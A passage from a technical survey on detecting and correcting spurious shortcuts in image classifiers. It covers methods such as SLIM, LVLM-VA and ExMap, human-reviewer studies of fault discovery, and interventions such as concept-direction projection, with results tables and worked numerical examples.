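The table compares the worst-group accuracy of a ResNet-50 after ordinary training, SLIM, and Sagawa and colleagues' method, which concentrates on the groups with the highest error and needs a group label for every training image. ISIC contains photographs of skin lesions, with coloured patches as the spurious feature. NICO and ImageNet-9 contain images of everyday objects in varying contexts.

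| Dataset | Yes-or-no answers (share of training set) | Ordinary training | SLIM | Group labels for all training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 120 (2.5%) | 62.6% | 89.1% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 200 (0.12%) | 47.7% | 89.4% | 88.9% |
| ISIC | 120 (0.7%) | 56.7% | 79.1% | 66.8% |
| NICO | 40 (1.8%) | 11.9% | 78.0% | 73.3% |
| ImageNet-9 | 180 (0.4%) | 55.3% | 68.1% | no labels available |

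At the measured speeds, labelling the groups of all 4,795 Waterbirds training images would take about six and a half hours, while SLIM's 120 answers take nine minutes. Each answer takes almost as long in either case, so nearly all of the saving comes from asking about fewer images. With SLIM, average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 91.7% on Waterbirds and from 94.9% to 90.1% on CelebA, but rose on ISIC.

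Workers also answered more consistently about attribution maps. On Waterbirds, an average of 95% of their answers about a map matched the most common answer, compared with 82% for the spurious feature. On NICO the figures were 95% and 70%, but workers there chose from many contexts, which gave them more ways to disagree than a yes-or-no question would.

Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 78.2% with 60 answers to 85.9% with 90, and hardly changed beyond 120 answers.

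The budget of 120 answers also leaves out the group labels needed to choose the size of the final training set by worst-group accuracy. SLIM's result depends strongly on that size. On Waterbirds, using 10% of the images gave the 89.1% in the table, but 12% gave 82.3% and 15% gave 83.5%. Xuan and colleagues used such comparisons to guide their settings, but a developer who does not yet know the shortcut lacks the group labels to make them.

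### Written concepts instead of verdicts

A developer cannot learn from a yes-or-no answer what the classifier should have used. Chai, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Analysis-based Concept Alignment*, asked crowd workers for that information directly, without clustering. The workers looked at 240 photographs with their attribution maps and, for each one, wrote down the concept that had misled the model and the concept it should have relied on. For example, the model classified a photograph of an art studio as a museum. The map highlighted a leather bag, while the useful clue was a camera.

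The method, AACA, keeps the ten most frequent concepts for each class and puts the useful ones into prompts for an image generator, such as an art studio containing a camera. It then ranks the generated pictures, preferring those on which the model is uncertain and which do not resemble the misleading concepts. Finally, it adds the top-ranked pictures to the training set and retrains the model.

Chai and colleagues tested this on 12 kinds of indoor scene with a vision transformer. Adding 1,500 selected images raised accuracy from 86.75% to 89.92%. Adding the same number without the ranking lowered it slightly, to 86.44%. The best method without human concepts selected images by the model's uncertainty and reached 88.08%. The concepts may therefore account for less than two points of the 3.17-point gain.

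Chai and colleagues also asked GPT-4, instead of the workers, to list ten concepts per class. Pictures made from its lists gave an average accuracy of at most 87.42%, and the team concludes that human involvement remains crucial. For an office, GPT-4 had proposed general concepts such as "computer", where people wrote "laptop". But 87.42% is higher than the 86.44% from unranked pictures based on human concepts, so the comparison favours people only if GPT-4's pictures were ranked the same way. The study did not measure worst-group accuracy.

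Workers earned $1.35 a task, equivalent to $10.65 an hour, so a task took about seven and a half minutes. If each task covered one photograph, writing concepts took about a hundred times as long as a yes-or-no answer in SLIM's trial. The extra time gives the developer a set of names that can guide data collection.

### A description per class

LVLM-VA, a method from Koebler and colleagues, needs even less human input. An expert describes each class in a sentence or two, and a vision-language model applies the description to individual images. For example, the description of a malignant lesion mentions asymmetry, irregular borders and several distinct colours.

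The software first selects the training images on which the classifier is most confident, on the assumption that shortcuts are easier to learn than core features and so produce confident answers. In a set of knee X-rays where the spurious feature was a letter marking the left or right leg, 56% of the selected images had such a letter, compared with the 25% expected in a random selection.

For each selected image, the software computes an attribution map based on Shapley values, sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by their total. Scores of 6, −2, 3 and 1 become 0.6, 0, 0.3 and 0.1, so each pixel $i$ has a share $p_i$ of the positive evidence. A *Gaussian mixture* then approximates this distribution with $J$ oval patches, each with a centre $\mu_j$, a spread $\Sigma_j$ and a weight $\pi_j$. With $z_i$ as the position of pixel $i$, the algorithm chooses the patches that maximise

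$$\sum_i p_i \log \Big( \sum_{j=1}^{J} \pi_j\, \mathcal N(z_i \mid \mu_j, \Sigma_j) \Big)$$

where $\mathcal N$ is the bell-shaped density of a patch. The weight $\pi_j$ equals the share of the positive evidence that patch $j$ accounts for. If a letter in the corner holds 30% of the evidence and has a patch to itself, that patch has a weight of 0.3. Each pixel goes to the patch most likely to have produced it.

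These clusters group pixels within one image by position alone, so they do not link the letter in one X-ray to the letter in another. LVLM-VA works without such links because its vision-language model evaluates every cluster in every selected image. The model receives the photograph, the cluster map, an overlay of the two, and the correct class with its description. It then produces an explanation of whether each cluster covers something relevant, which a second language model converts into a yes or no for each cluster. The rejected clusters form the mask $A$ for the right-reasons loss, and the classifier trains further on a mixture of masked and ordinary images.

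Koebler and colleagues first tested this on handwritten digits with a grey patch in one corner. The shade of the patch revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. With 256 masked images, the method was nearly as accurate as with exact masks of the patches. Raising $\lambda$ to about 100,000 helped, but accuracy collapsed at higher values because the first term of the loss became negligible.

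The medical tests were harder. The knee classifier learned from 1,000 X-rays. A letter appeared on half of the X-rays of healthy knees but on only 2.5% of those of arthritic knees. The skin classifier learned from 3,600 photographs. Half of the benign lesions had coloured bandages next to them, but only ten of the 1,800 malignant ones did. The table gives averages over seven training runs. The balanced-subset method discards images until all groups are the same size. Last-layer retraining adjusts only the network's final layer, using balanced data. Training twice gives extra weight to images that a first network got wrong.

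| Method | Knee, average of groups | Knee, worst group | Skin, average of groups | Skin, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 58.8% | 3.0% | 74.0% | 23.0% |
| LVLM-VA | 59.5% | 19.1% | 74.9% | 44.6% |
| Balanced subset | 48.7% | 34.6% | 63.8% | 50.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | 57.1% | 2.6% | 68.7% | 17.7% |
| Training twice | 56.9% | 4.7% | 72.4% | 31.0% |

LVLM-VA is the only method that improved accuracy on the worst group in both datasets without lowering average accuracy. The balanced subset did better on the worst group in both cases, but its average accuracy fell by about ten points. Only ten malignant lesions appear next to bandages, so a balanced set of skin photographs contains 40 images, which probably explains the loss. None of the results would justify using the knee classifier, because even after LVLM-VA it was right on only 19% of the worst group, while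 guessing between the two possible answers would be right half of the time.

More accurate verdicts raise worst-group accuracy only a little. With GPT-4o, the model in the main experiments, the verdicts on clusters containing a letter were right 87% of the time, and worst-group accuracy on knees rose by 16 points. With GPT-5, those verdicts were always right and the gain was 20 points, but worst-group accuracy was still only about 23%. The remaining errors must have other causes, such as imprecise masks, the strength of the loss or the small training set. The shape of the clusters also matters. When Koebler and colleagues used regions from the Segment Anything Model, the verdicts were just as accurate, but the gain fell from 16 points to 11 because the regions often joined the letter to part of the knee.

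Koebler and colleagues also questioned 18 people with a background in data science and some familiarity with medical images. The participants agreed with the model's choice of irrelevant clusters in 88% of cases and with its reasoning in 87%. In their view, the attribution maps matched their expectations better after the correction in 86% of cases.

However, the method did not discover the shortcuts in these tests, because the instructions to the vision-language model already named bandages, or the letters L and R, as spurious features. For skin lesions, describing the core feature may be enough, since anything outside the lesion is irrelevant, and the model did reject clusters with neither lesion nor bandage. For knees, the model could not judge which part of the joint mattered, so it rejected only the letters it had been told about. A class description therefore replaces a cluster verdict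 only when an expert can describe either the core feature or what to ignore.

### Clustering with no reviewer

Skipping human review of the clusters saves the most labelling. *ExMap* (Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer, 2024) does this by treating each cluster of attribution maps as if it were a spurious feature. It forms the clusters as in Spectral Relevance Analysis, but from all classes at once, using a validation set without group labels. Each image's class and cluster together define its *pseudo-group*, so two classes and two clusters make four pseudo-groups.

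Any method that needs group labels can use pseudo-groups instead. Chakraborty and colleagues mainly retrained the network's last layer on equal numbers of images from each pseudo-group, so that an image's cluster no longer helped to predict its class. For comparison, they also retrained it using true group labels and using groups from GEORGE, an earlier method that clusters the network's features without attribution. The table gives worst-group accuracy. In Colored MNIST, the spurious feature is the colour of the handwritten digits. In UrbanCars, the task is to tell city cars from country cars, and the spurious feature is either the background or an object next to the car.

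| Dataset | Ordinary training | Clusters of features (GEORGE) | Clusters of attribution maps (ExMap) | True group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 76.8% | 91.7% | 92.5% | 92.1% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 83.3% | 84.4% | 86.9% |
| Colored MNIST | 39.6% | 71.7% | 72.5% | 74.2% |
| UrbanCars, background | 55.6% | 69.1% | 71.4% | 77.5% |
| UrbanCars, object | 50.8% | 76.9% | 79.2% | 84.7% |

Most of the gain over ordinary training comes from using pseudo-groups of any kind. Attribution maps add 0.8 to 2.3 points over clusters of features. The Waterbirds result is weaker evidence than it looks. In the validation set, 133 waterbirds appear on water and 133 on land, and the landbirds split almost as evenly, so the background hardly predicts the class even before balancing. The rise from 41.1% to 84.4% on CelebA is more convincing because its validation set has only 182 blond men among 3,056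 blond people.

Pseudo-groups can work better than true labels when a reviewer knows about only one of two spurious features. In UrbanCars, the two features are the background and an accompanying object. When both were present and Chakraborty and colleagues balanced the true labels for the background alone, the drop in accuracy on cars with an unusual object grew from 14.2 points to 29.2. ExMap reduced that drop to 9.9 points without labels for either feature. But when the background and object were both unusual, accuracy still dropped by 30.7 points with ExMap, compared with 14.2 when the developer had labels for both features.

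ExMap balances the clusters without anyone deciding which ones are spurious. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 waterbirds have maps centred on webbed feet, and that 50 of 1,000 landbirds fall into the same cluster by mistake. A balanced set contains 50 images from each of the four pseudo-groups, so maps centred on feet are as common among landbirds as among waterbirds. The last layer would then learn to discount webbed feet, even though they are a core feature. A reviewer could prevent this by marking the cluster as core. Benchmarks are unlikely to reveal the problem, because their designers chose or built them around a strong spurious feature that tends to dominate the clusters.

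Without a reviewer, the clusters also remain unnamed. The developer gets a retrained classifier but does not learn whether the old one relied on water, a watermark or a hospital's lettering, so they cannot tell which other classifiers trained on the same data might have the same fault.

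## Do people recognise the faults that the clusters show?

A verdict on a cluster can replace thousands of masks only if the reviewer notices what is wrong with the cluster. Reviewers *recognise* a fault when they identify it after a warning or pick it from a short list, and *discover* it when they notice it without a hint and can describe it in their own words. An audit for unknown shortcuts needs reviewers to discover faults, but most studies have tested something easier. Ghorbani and colleagues' participants could see that the segments in an ACE cluster belonged together, and the experts who tried AttributionScanner found it useful, but neither result shows that people can find a fault nobody has pointed out.

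### Planted faults and unsuspecting reviewers

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations help people detect a shortcut they have no reason to suspect. It found that explanations mostly do not help, which became a challenge for later methods.

The researchers planted one of three spurious features in the training images: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. The feature appeared in only one class, such as hand X-rays of children before puberty. Other classifiers graded arthritis in knee X-rays or distinguished ten dog breeds. To check whether a classifier relied on the feature, they added it to images that the classifier had assigned to other classes. They called the classifier spurious if more than 85% of these images switched to the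 class with the feature, and normal if fewer than 10% did.

The first test compared attribution maps by computer, using a similarity score on which identical images score 1 and random ones close to 0. On tagged hand X-rays, the spurious classifier's maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81 against an ideal map that marked only the tag. For the blurred background, the score was at most 0.21. The maps also raised false alarms, since those from a normal classifier, which did not rely on the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61 against the ideal map for the tag. A bright patch over a tag is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut unless the reviewer also checks whether the tag changes the prediction.

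On X-rays without the tag, the similarity between the spurious and normal classifiers' maps was only 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four attribution methods. This is weak by Adebayo and colleagues' own rule of thumb, so the maps did differ. But a reviewer usually has only one classifier and no normal copy to compare it with.

In the second part of the study, 200 people assessed a dog-breed classifier. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Adebayo and colleagues warned one group about possible spurious features but not the other. Participants saw attribution maps, TCAV scores for chosen concepts, the training images that most influenced a prediction, or only the predictions. They rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings, with an asterisk for statistically significant results.

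| Explanation | No warning, normal classifier | No warning, spurious classifier | Warning, normal classifier | Warning, spurious classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution maps | 4* | 3* | 4* | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4* | 3* | 3 | 2* |
| Influential training images | 3* | 3* | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Among people who received no warning, those who saw any of the explanations gave the spurious classifier a median rating of 3, compared with 4 for those who saw only predictions. The explanations made them more cautious, but not enough to reject it. Those who saw influential training images were just as cautious about the normal classifier. Only people who had received a warning and saw TCAV scores clearly rejected the spurious classifier, and TCAV requires someone to choose the concepts in advance.

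Ratings of this type only indirectly measure whether people noticed a fault. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, report that people in their pilot studies judged a model to be fit for use even when they knew it was biased. A rating of 3 could therefore come from someone who noticed the fault but did not think it serious.

The participants also did not see clusters. Clustering a whole dataset could show reviewers images with the tag that they would not have thought to look for, but only if the algorithm isolates the tag. When Adebayo and colleagues ran ACE's segmentation step on their images, it separated the tag in only 25% of the examples, and it was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

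*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds with a numerical measure of how well any type of explanation can reveal an unknown spurious feature, and concludes that some types may be effective. Explanations must differ measurably for a person to discover a fault, but the person must also notice the difference and judge it to be a fault.

### From two clusters to a written description

Kuhn and colleagues cite Adebayo and colleagues' criticism as a reason for describing their clusters in words. Their method starts with a vision transformer and a set of validation images. It averages the last-block features of all patches in each image, compresses each average to 50 numbers, and uses k-means to sort the images into two clusters. It then looks for patches that distinguish the 20 most central images of one cluster from those of the other.

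Each patch in a transformer has a *key*, a list of numbers that helps determine how much information other patches take from it. The method averages a patch's keys from the 12 parallel parts of the last block into one list, $K(p)$. The patch's score is its average distance from the patches in the other cluster:

$$P(p) = \frac{1}{|C_{\text{other}}|}\sum_{q \in C_{\text{other}}} \lVert K(p) - K(q) \rVert$$

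Suppose the other cluster has two patches of skin, with keys (0, 1) and (3, 0). A bandage patch with the key (0, 4) is 3 from the first and 5 from the second, so it scores 4. Another patch of skin, with the key (1, 1), scores about 1.6. The method keeps the 200 highest-scoring patches for each cluster.

This score measures what distinguishes the clusters, which isn't necessarily what drives the predictions. The method uses no attribution map here, so the evidence that the patches matter has to come from removing them later.

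A vision-language model, LLaVA, then describes each selected patch in a few words. A second language model summarises the descriptions in one sentence about a possible shortcut. For knee X-rays, the sentence mentioned letters and numbers such as "L", "R" and "14". A reviewer can read these sentences and decide which cluster shows a shortcut.

For their accuracy tests, however, Kuhn and colleagues let software choose the cluster. It picked the cluster $c$ with the highest value of

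$$h_c + e^{-b_c^{\text{major}}} + \big(1 - e^{-b_c^{\text{minor}}}\big)$$

Here $h_c$ is higher when one class dominates the cluster more. The two $b$ terms are Brier scores, one for the cluster's majority class and one for its other images. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answers. The formula favours clusters where the classifier is confidently right about the majority and confidently wrong about the rest.

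For example, a cluster might contain 95 benign lesions and 5 malignant ones, all with bandages, and the classifier might give each a 90% chance of being benign. The Brier scores are 0.01 for the benign lesions and 0.81 for the malignant ones. If the classes are balanced across the dataset, the three terms are about 0.71, 0.99 and 0.56, for a total of 2.26. A cluster split evenly between the classes, with every image given a 90% probability of its correct class, would total 1.00. But a core feature can also produce a cluster dominated by one class with confident, correct predictions, which raises the first two terms. Only the third term reflects the errors that a shortcut would cause.

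Finally, the method removes patches similar to the suspicious ones. A nearest-neighbour classifier compares the key of each patch in a new image with the keys of high-scoring patches from the chosen cluster and low-scoring patches from the other cluster. If the key is closer to the suspicious group, the method drops the patch. A transformer can process any number of patches, and the remaining ones keep their position information. The method then retrains the last layer on the reduced images.

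### What removing the patches achieved

Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. The first two, skin-lesion photographs and knee X-rays, had much the same spurious features as in Koebler and colleagues' tests. Bandages appeared mostly next to benign lesions, and letters mostly on healthy knees. In the third, the classifier had to distinguish ImageNet's watermarked cartons from storage chests without watermarks. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs. The last column shows the best of three earlier correction methods, which Kuhn and colleagues say require group labels.

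| Dataset | Original classifier | Patches removed | Patches removed, last layer retrained | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 51.7% | 61.0% | 74.7% | 66.3% |
| Knee X-rays | 37.3% | 80.0% | 81.7% | 47.7% |
| Watermarked ImageNet | 69.0% | 75.0% | 87.0% | 80.3% |

Average accuracy also rose, by 2.5 to 4.5 points. On the knee dataset, removing the patches produced nearly all of the gain, which is good evidence that the letters had been misleading the classifier. On the other two datasets, retraining contributed more than removing patches did. The final figures have standard deviations of 6 to 7 points, so the lead over the best earlier method is much clearer for the knee dataset than for the other two.

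The removal was also fairly selective. The method dropped at least one patch from every knee X-ray with a letter and from none without one. It did so for 89.6% of skin lesion photographs with a bandage and 5.0% of those without, and for 86.0% of ImageNet images with a watermark and 8.5% of those without. The whole procedure took about two minutes or less on a laptop.

These results support the patches and the automatic choice of cluster, but they don't show whether a reviewer would have chosen the same cluster. This is why Kuhn and colleagues' separate study of people matters.

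### Choosing the right sentence

Fifty people took part in that study. For each dataset, they read a description and three sentences about possible shortcuts, written by three language models, and chose the sentence most likely to describe a real shortcut, without seeing any images. On average, they were right 91.2% of the time. Random guessing would have been right 51.3% of the time, because more than one sentence was often correct.

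If a share $s$ of participants knew the answer and the rest guessed at random, accuracy would be $s + 0.513(1 - s)$. An accuracy of 0.912 then gives $s \approx 0.82$. People therefore seem to have recognised the shortcut in about four out of five cases, which is a strong result for readers who had no pictures and were not already familiar with the data.

But much of the discovery was done before the participants started. The software had already selected the suspicious cluster, and Kuhn and colleagues had checked by hand that the correct feature was always among the answers. The study also left out CelebA, where the method had not captured the expected feature. Some answers indicated that the feature was a fault. One for skin lesions described blue and yellow circles "rather than actual skin cancer features", so a participant could choose it without knowing anything about skin cancer.

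Participants also never saw sentences about the other cluster, so the study could not measure false alarms. A reviewer who accepted every suggested shortcut would have scored very well, but in an audit could not have told real faults from false alarms. This gap is serious because the language models were prompted to look for shortcuts, and their output included some for harmless clusters too. For knees, one model's output listed a repeated pattern of bones or shadowy shapes as a possible shortcut. For skin lesions, another's said that the classifier might be relying on the presence of skin.

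Kuhn and colleagues regard 91.2% as a lower bound because experts using the method would also see the images. That may be true for recognising faults under the same conditions, but it doesn't follow for discovering them, when nobody has checked the answers in advance and the reviewer also has to consider harmless clusters.

### When reviewers write their own hypotheses

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) set a task much closer to discovering faults. They asked 15 computer science students to look at clusters of images and describe in their own words where a network performed badly. The network detected objects in everyday photographs, and its faults had arisen naturally.

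Two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, formed clusters from the images' features and the network's errors. For comparison, the students also saw random collections of errors, without knowing which method had produced each set. They saw 20 images at a time and wrote 180 hypotheses in total. Johnson and colleagues then searched for new photographs that matched each hypothesis. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the network's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than on the object class as a whole. For example, "trains in snow" would be correct if the network found 70% of all trains but only 33% of trains in snow.

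There were enough photographs to test 136 hypotheses. Students' hypotheses were right 73% of the time with Domino, 49% with PlaneSpot and 35% with random errors. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Clustering can therefore help people find real faults, but the benefit depends heavily on the algorithm, and even with Domino about a quarter of the hypotheses were wrong.

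Clusters that were easy to describe were no more likely to lead to correct hypotheses. Among hypotheses that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses based on the two algorithms. Johnson and colleagues suspect that this is because the algorithms favour images that the network gets wrong. For example, if a network fails on 20 of 200 photographs of skis on a car roof, a cluster of those 20 looks coherent even though the network is right on 90% of such photographs.

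Reviewers also disagreed with each other. Three students saw each cluster, and all three wrote equivalent hypotheses for only 25% of the clusters, while all three differed for 30%. *HiBug2* (2025) also notes that people can define and label the same group of images very differently, and that the field has no standard test for these methods.

The study is limited evidence about shortcuts because the students identified where the network failed but did not have to explain why, and they saw no attribution maps.

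### Concepts compared with a plain grid of images

Sixt and colleagues asked people to identify the features a network relied on. They created pictures of two imaginary animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their legs. In the training images, colour and block shape were also related to the class, while background and posture were not. The researchers changed one attribute at a time to confirm what the network used. Changing the leg position reversed 41.7% of its predictions, while changing the colour reversed 7.1%.

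Each of the 240 participants saw the network's behaviour in one of three forms. One group saw 50 images in a grid, sorted by the network's score. Another saw concepts that an algorithm had extracted from the network's features by matrix factorisation, shown as rows of example images with highlighted regions. The third saw images altered step by step to change the network's prediction. After watching training videos, participants judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network.

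After exclusions, 192 responses remained. People were right on 80.8% of questions with the plain grid, 84.5% with the altered images and 32.2% with the concepts. Guessing would have given 50%, so the concepts misled people. Of those who saw the concepts, 18.6% realised that the background was irrelevant, compared with 95.8% of those who saw the grid.

Many participants could not tell what a highlighted region was meant to show, an ambiguity that also affects attribution maps. The result may exaggerate the problem, because the extracted concepts correlated only weakly with the network's score (0.21 to 0.34) and another algorithm might have produced more useful ones.

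Only 59.2% of the people who used the plain grid noticed that colour mattered. The questions named the attributes in all three groups, so participants did not have to think of colour themselves. Still, the study shows why cluster review needs to be compared with looking at photographs sorted by score.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Several recent studies test whether people understand concepts. An audit requires this understanding, but having it does not show that people can find faults. Elisha and colleagues gave 58 people the same kind of matching task that Grobrügge and colleagues used. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025), 72 people named sets of images and picked out images that did not belong. The survey in *FaCT* (2025) received 38 complete responses about how interpretable concepts were, with each concept represented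 by its ten strongest images. Different participants saw the same concepts with and without attribution maps. This comparison would be equally useful in a study of auditing.

The task in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) is closer to an audit. Participants inspected concepts shown as ten image patches and marked those that did not focus on the right object. However, the instructions first explained shortcuts, using the example of a model that identifies wolves by snow, and said that the models had this type of fault. The task therefore tested whether participants could recognise a type of fault they had been told about.

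*DEXTER* (2025) includes a study with 100 crowd workers, part of which tested whether written reports could reveal bias in a classifier. Like Kuhn and colleagues' study, it concerns what people learn from text, whereas a reviewer of clusters has to interpret images.

Even a clear explanation may not make people suspicious. *When more precision is worse* (2026) reports that participants did not seem to care whether a concept-based explanation suggested that an AI system had used the background of a scene. A reviewer with the same attitude could see the water in a cluster of waterbirds and not report it as a fault.

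### An experiment that would test discovery

None of these studies appears to combine clusters of important regions, a shortcut that participants aren't told about, and a count of false alarms. An experiment with all three could start with pairs of classifiers, one with a planted shortcut and one without, checked against Adebayo and colleagues' thresholds. The planted features should include a tag in a fixed place, an object whose position varies between images, and a change with no clear outline, such as blur.

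The researchers would assign reviewers at random to one of three displays: clusters with attribution maps, the same maps in random order, or photographs sorted by class score. Each display would contain the same number of images, and all reviewers would have the same amount of time. Reviewers shown clusters would see every cluster, including the harmless ones. The researchers would ask reviewers to assess the classifier, without mentioning shortcuts, and to write down any concerns in their own words.

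Judges who did not know which display a reviewer had used would compare these answers with the planted feature. They would also test any other suspected fault on new images, as Johnson and colleagues did, because a reviewer might find a real fault that nobody had planted. The false-alarm rate would be the share of reviewers who reported a shortcut in a normal classifier. If 80% of reviewers reported a shortcut in the spurious classifier but 60% also reported one in the normal classifier, general suspicion would explain most of the apparent success.

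The experiment would need roughly 90 reviewers per display to distinguish a discovery rate of 50% from one of 70%, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is feasible for everyday photographs. Sixt and colleagues estimated that testing one explanation against their plain grid would cost about £1,400. Testing with medical images would be more expensive because the reviewers would need to be specialists.

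The random-order maps would show whether clustering helps. The sorted photographs would test the whole procedure, because if reviewers found just as many planted shortcuts by looking at them, there would be little reason to compute and cluster attribution maps for discovery.

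## How can a suspected fault be confirmed and corrected?

If many photographs in a cluster have high attribution scores on a watermark, for example, the classifier may be relying on it. But the watermark could just lie next to whatever the classifier uses, or the attribution maps could be wrong. To test the hypothesis, a developer changes the suspected feature, leaves the rest of the image unchanged and measures how the prediction changes.

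Lapuschkin and colleagues tested a suspected fault by removing the source tag from a horse photograph and adding it to a picture of a car. A developer can also suppress the suspect feature inside the network, much as Achara and colleagues scaled down the internal features at suspicious locations.

### A suspicion that survives and one that fails

Anders and colleagues measure a classifier's sensitivity to a feature by adding it to clean images:

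$$S = \frac{1}{|X^-|}\sum_{x \in X^-} \lVert f(h(x)) - f(x) \rVert$$

Here $X^-$ is the set of clean images, $h$ adds the feature, and $f$ gives the classifier's output. Adding a feature is often easier than removing it. For example, an opaque watermark destroys the pixels beneath it, so software that removes the mark has to estimate them.

Suppose a reviewer finds two clusters for the class "fire engine", one whose maps highlight a website's logo and another whose maps highlight traffic cones. The developer takes four photographs of other vehicles and makes three copies of each, adding the logo to the first, a traffic cone to the second and a grey patch of similar size to the third. The patch is a control, because covering part of any picture can change the prediction a little. The table gives made-up probabilities for "fire engine".

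| Photograph | Unaltered | Grey patch | Logo | Cone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 12% | 55% | 13% |
| 2 | 20% | 19% | 70% | 18% |
| 3 | 5% | 8% | 40% | 9% |
| 4 | 15% | 13% | 65% | 14% |
| Sensitivity $S$, in points | | 2 | 45 | 2.5 |

The logo raises the probability every time, by 45 points on average, which confirms the first suspicion. The cone has hardly more effect than a grey patch. The classifier might still rely on cones when they stand next to a large red vehicle, so the developer should also paint the cones out of some fire-engine photographs. If the average probability for those photographs falls only from 90% to 89%, the second suspicion fails this test too.

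The formula ignores the direction of each change, so a feature that raises half the scores and lowers the others can also have a high sensitivity. Even a large, consistent rise shows only that the classifier relies on the feature. Adding a ladder to a lorry might raise the "fire engine" score as much as adding the logo does, but the reviewer would still have to decide that the ladder is a core feature and the logo a spurious one.

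### Ranking a thousand classes by suspicion

Anders and colleagues carried out the whole procedure on ImageNet, from finding suspicious clusters to suppressing the features those clusters revealed. Lapuschkin and colleagues had compared the eigenvalues of 20 classes by eye, but this is impractical for 1,000, so Anders and colleagues first ranked the classes automatically.

For each class, they described every attribution map by its entries in the eigenvectors from Spectral Relevance Analysis and clustered these descriptions in several ways. Let $x_i$ be the description of map $i$, $\mu_k$ the mean of cluster $c_k$, and $\mu$ the mean of all maps. The scatter within and between the clusters is

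$$S^{(w)} = \sum_k \sum_{x_i \in c_k} (x_i-\mu_k)(x_i-\mu_k)^\top, \qquad S^{(b)} = \sum_k (\mu_k-\mu)(\mu_k-\mu)^\top$$

A standard technique, Fisher discriminant analysis, finds the directions in which the second quantity is largest relative to the first. This gives a separability score $R$ for each clustering $C$, and the score of the class is the average over the set $\mathbb{K}$ of clusterings:

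$$\tau = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{K}|}\sum_{C \in \mathbb{K}} R(C)$$

If each map is a single number, the clusters {0, 2} and {10, 12} have a scatter of 4 within clusters and 50 between them, a ratio of 12.5. Replacing the second cluster with {3, 5} lowers the ratio to about 1.1.

To check the ranking, the researchers looked by hand for suspicious features in the 20 classes with the highest $\tau$, the 20 with the lowest and 63 random ones. Among the top 20, a high $\tau$ strongly indicated suspicious features. In the other two sets, such features turned up only sporadically and $\tau$ predicted them no better than chance, so a class with a low $\tau$ may still have them.

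The ranking also can't replace the reviewer. Of the 32 clusters for the "swimming trunks" class, the two that contributed most to the score contained valid pictures of trunks. The third-ranked cluster contained bare male upper bodies, which Anders and colleagues judged spurious.

An experiment with handwritten digits shows that an intervention can reveal a shortcut that clustering misses. For each of the ten digits, the researchers coloured 20% of its training images and trained a separate network. They then coloured every validation image to see whether each network changed its prediction to its coloured digit. The network trained with some 8s coloured often did, but its separability score was close to zero.

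### Adding the feature to other classes

Anders and colleagues' first remedy was to make the feature useless as a clue to the class. For a watermark, they cut the mark out by hand and pasted it onto training images from all classes, then fine-tuned VGG-16 for ten epochs on 100 ImageNet classes. They fine-tuned a control network the same way on unaltered images, so any difference between the two networks should come from the pasted marks.

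They added the suspected feature to every validation image and tested both networks on the results. The corrected network was clearly more accurate than the control when the added feature was Chinese characters on cartons or the cutting pattern on jigsaw puzzles, and slightly more accurate when it was mannequin heads in the class "stole", a kind of shawl. Its accuracy on unaltered images did not visibly decline.

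In the class "garbage truck", the suspicious cluster lay far from the other maps, and its images all had the same watermark, which received high attribution scores. But adding the watermark to every validation image hardly changed either network's accuracy, so the shortcut had less effect than the cluster suggested. The watermark may matter only when a truck is also present, or its influence may be too weak to change many predictions.

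### Removing a direction inside the network

A mannequin's head has no fixed set of pixels to cut and paste. For features like this, Anders and colleagues used Kim and colleagues' concept activation vectors, training the linear classifier on images from one class only. An extra layer in the network then uses the resulting direction $v$, scaled to length 1, to replace the activations $x$ with

$$h(x) = (I - vv^\top)\,x + vv^\top z$$

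where $I$ is the identity matrix and $z$ is the average activation of the clean images. Every image ends up with the same amount of the feature, and everything at right angles to $v$ stays as it was.

Suppose a layer has one activation for watermarks and one for cardboard. An image has $x = (5, 3)$ and the clean average is $z = (1, 2)$. If $v = (1, 0)$, the projection gives $(1, 3)$, which removes the watermark's excess and keeps the cardboard. But if the linear classifier has also partly learned to detect cardboard, so that $v = (0.8, 0.6)$, the projection gives about $(1.96, 0.72)$, which removes most of the evidence for the carton itself.

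This method needs no retraining. The researchers tried it on a VGG-16 network trained on images of skin lesions, in which coloured bandages appear only next to common moles (the class "melanocytic nevus"). They added the bandage direction to the activations of every image, then switched on the projection. The table gives the average probabilities of the true class and of "melanocytic nevus" on the training images. The two can add up to more than 1 because "melanocytic nevus" is the true class for many of the images.

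| Layer | Probability of | Unaltered | Direction added | Direction added, then projected out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | True class | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| | Melanocytic nevus | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| 4 | True class | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| | Melanocytic nevus | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| 10 | True class | 0.97 | 0.11 | 0.96 |
| | Melanocytic nevus | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

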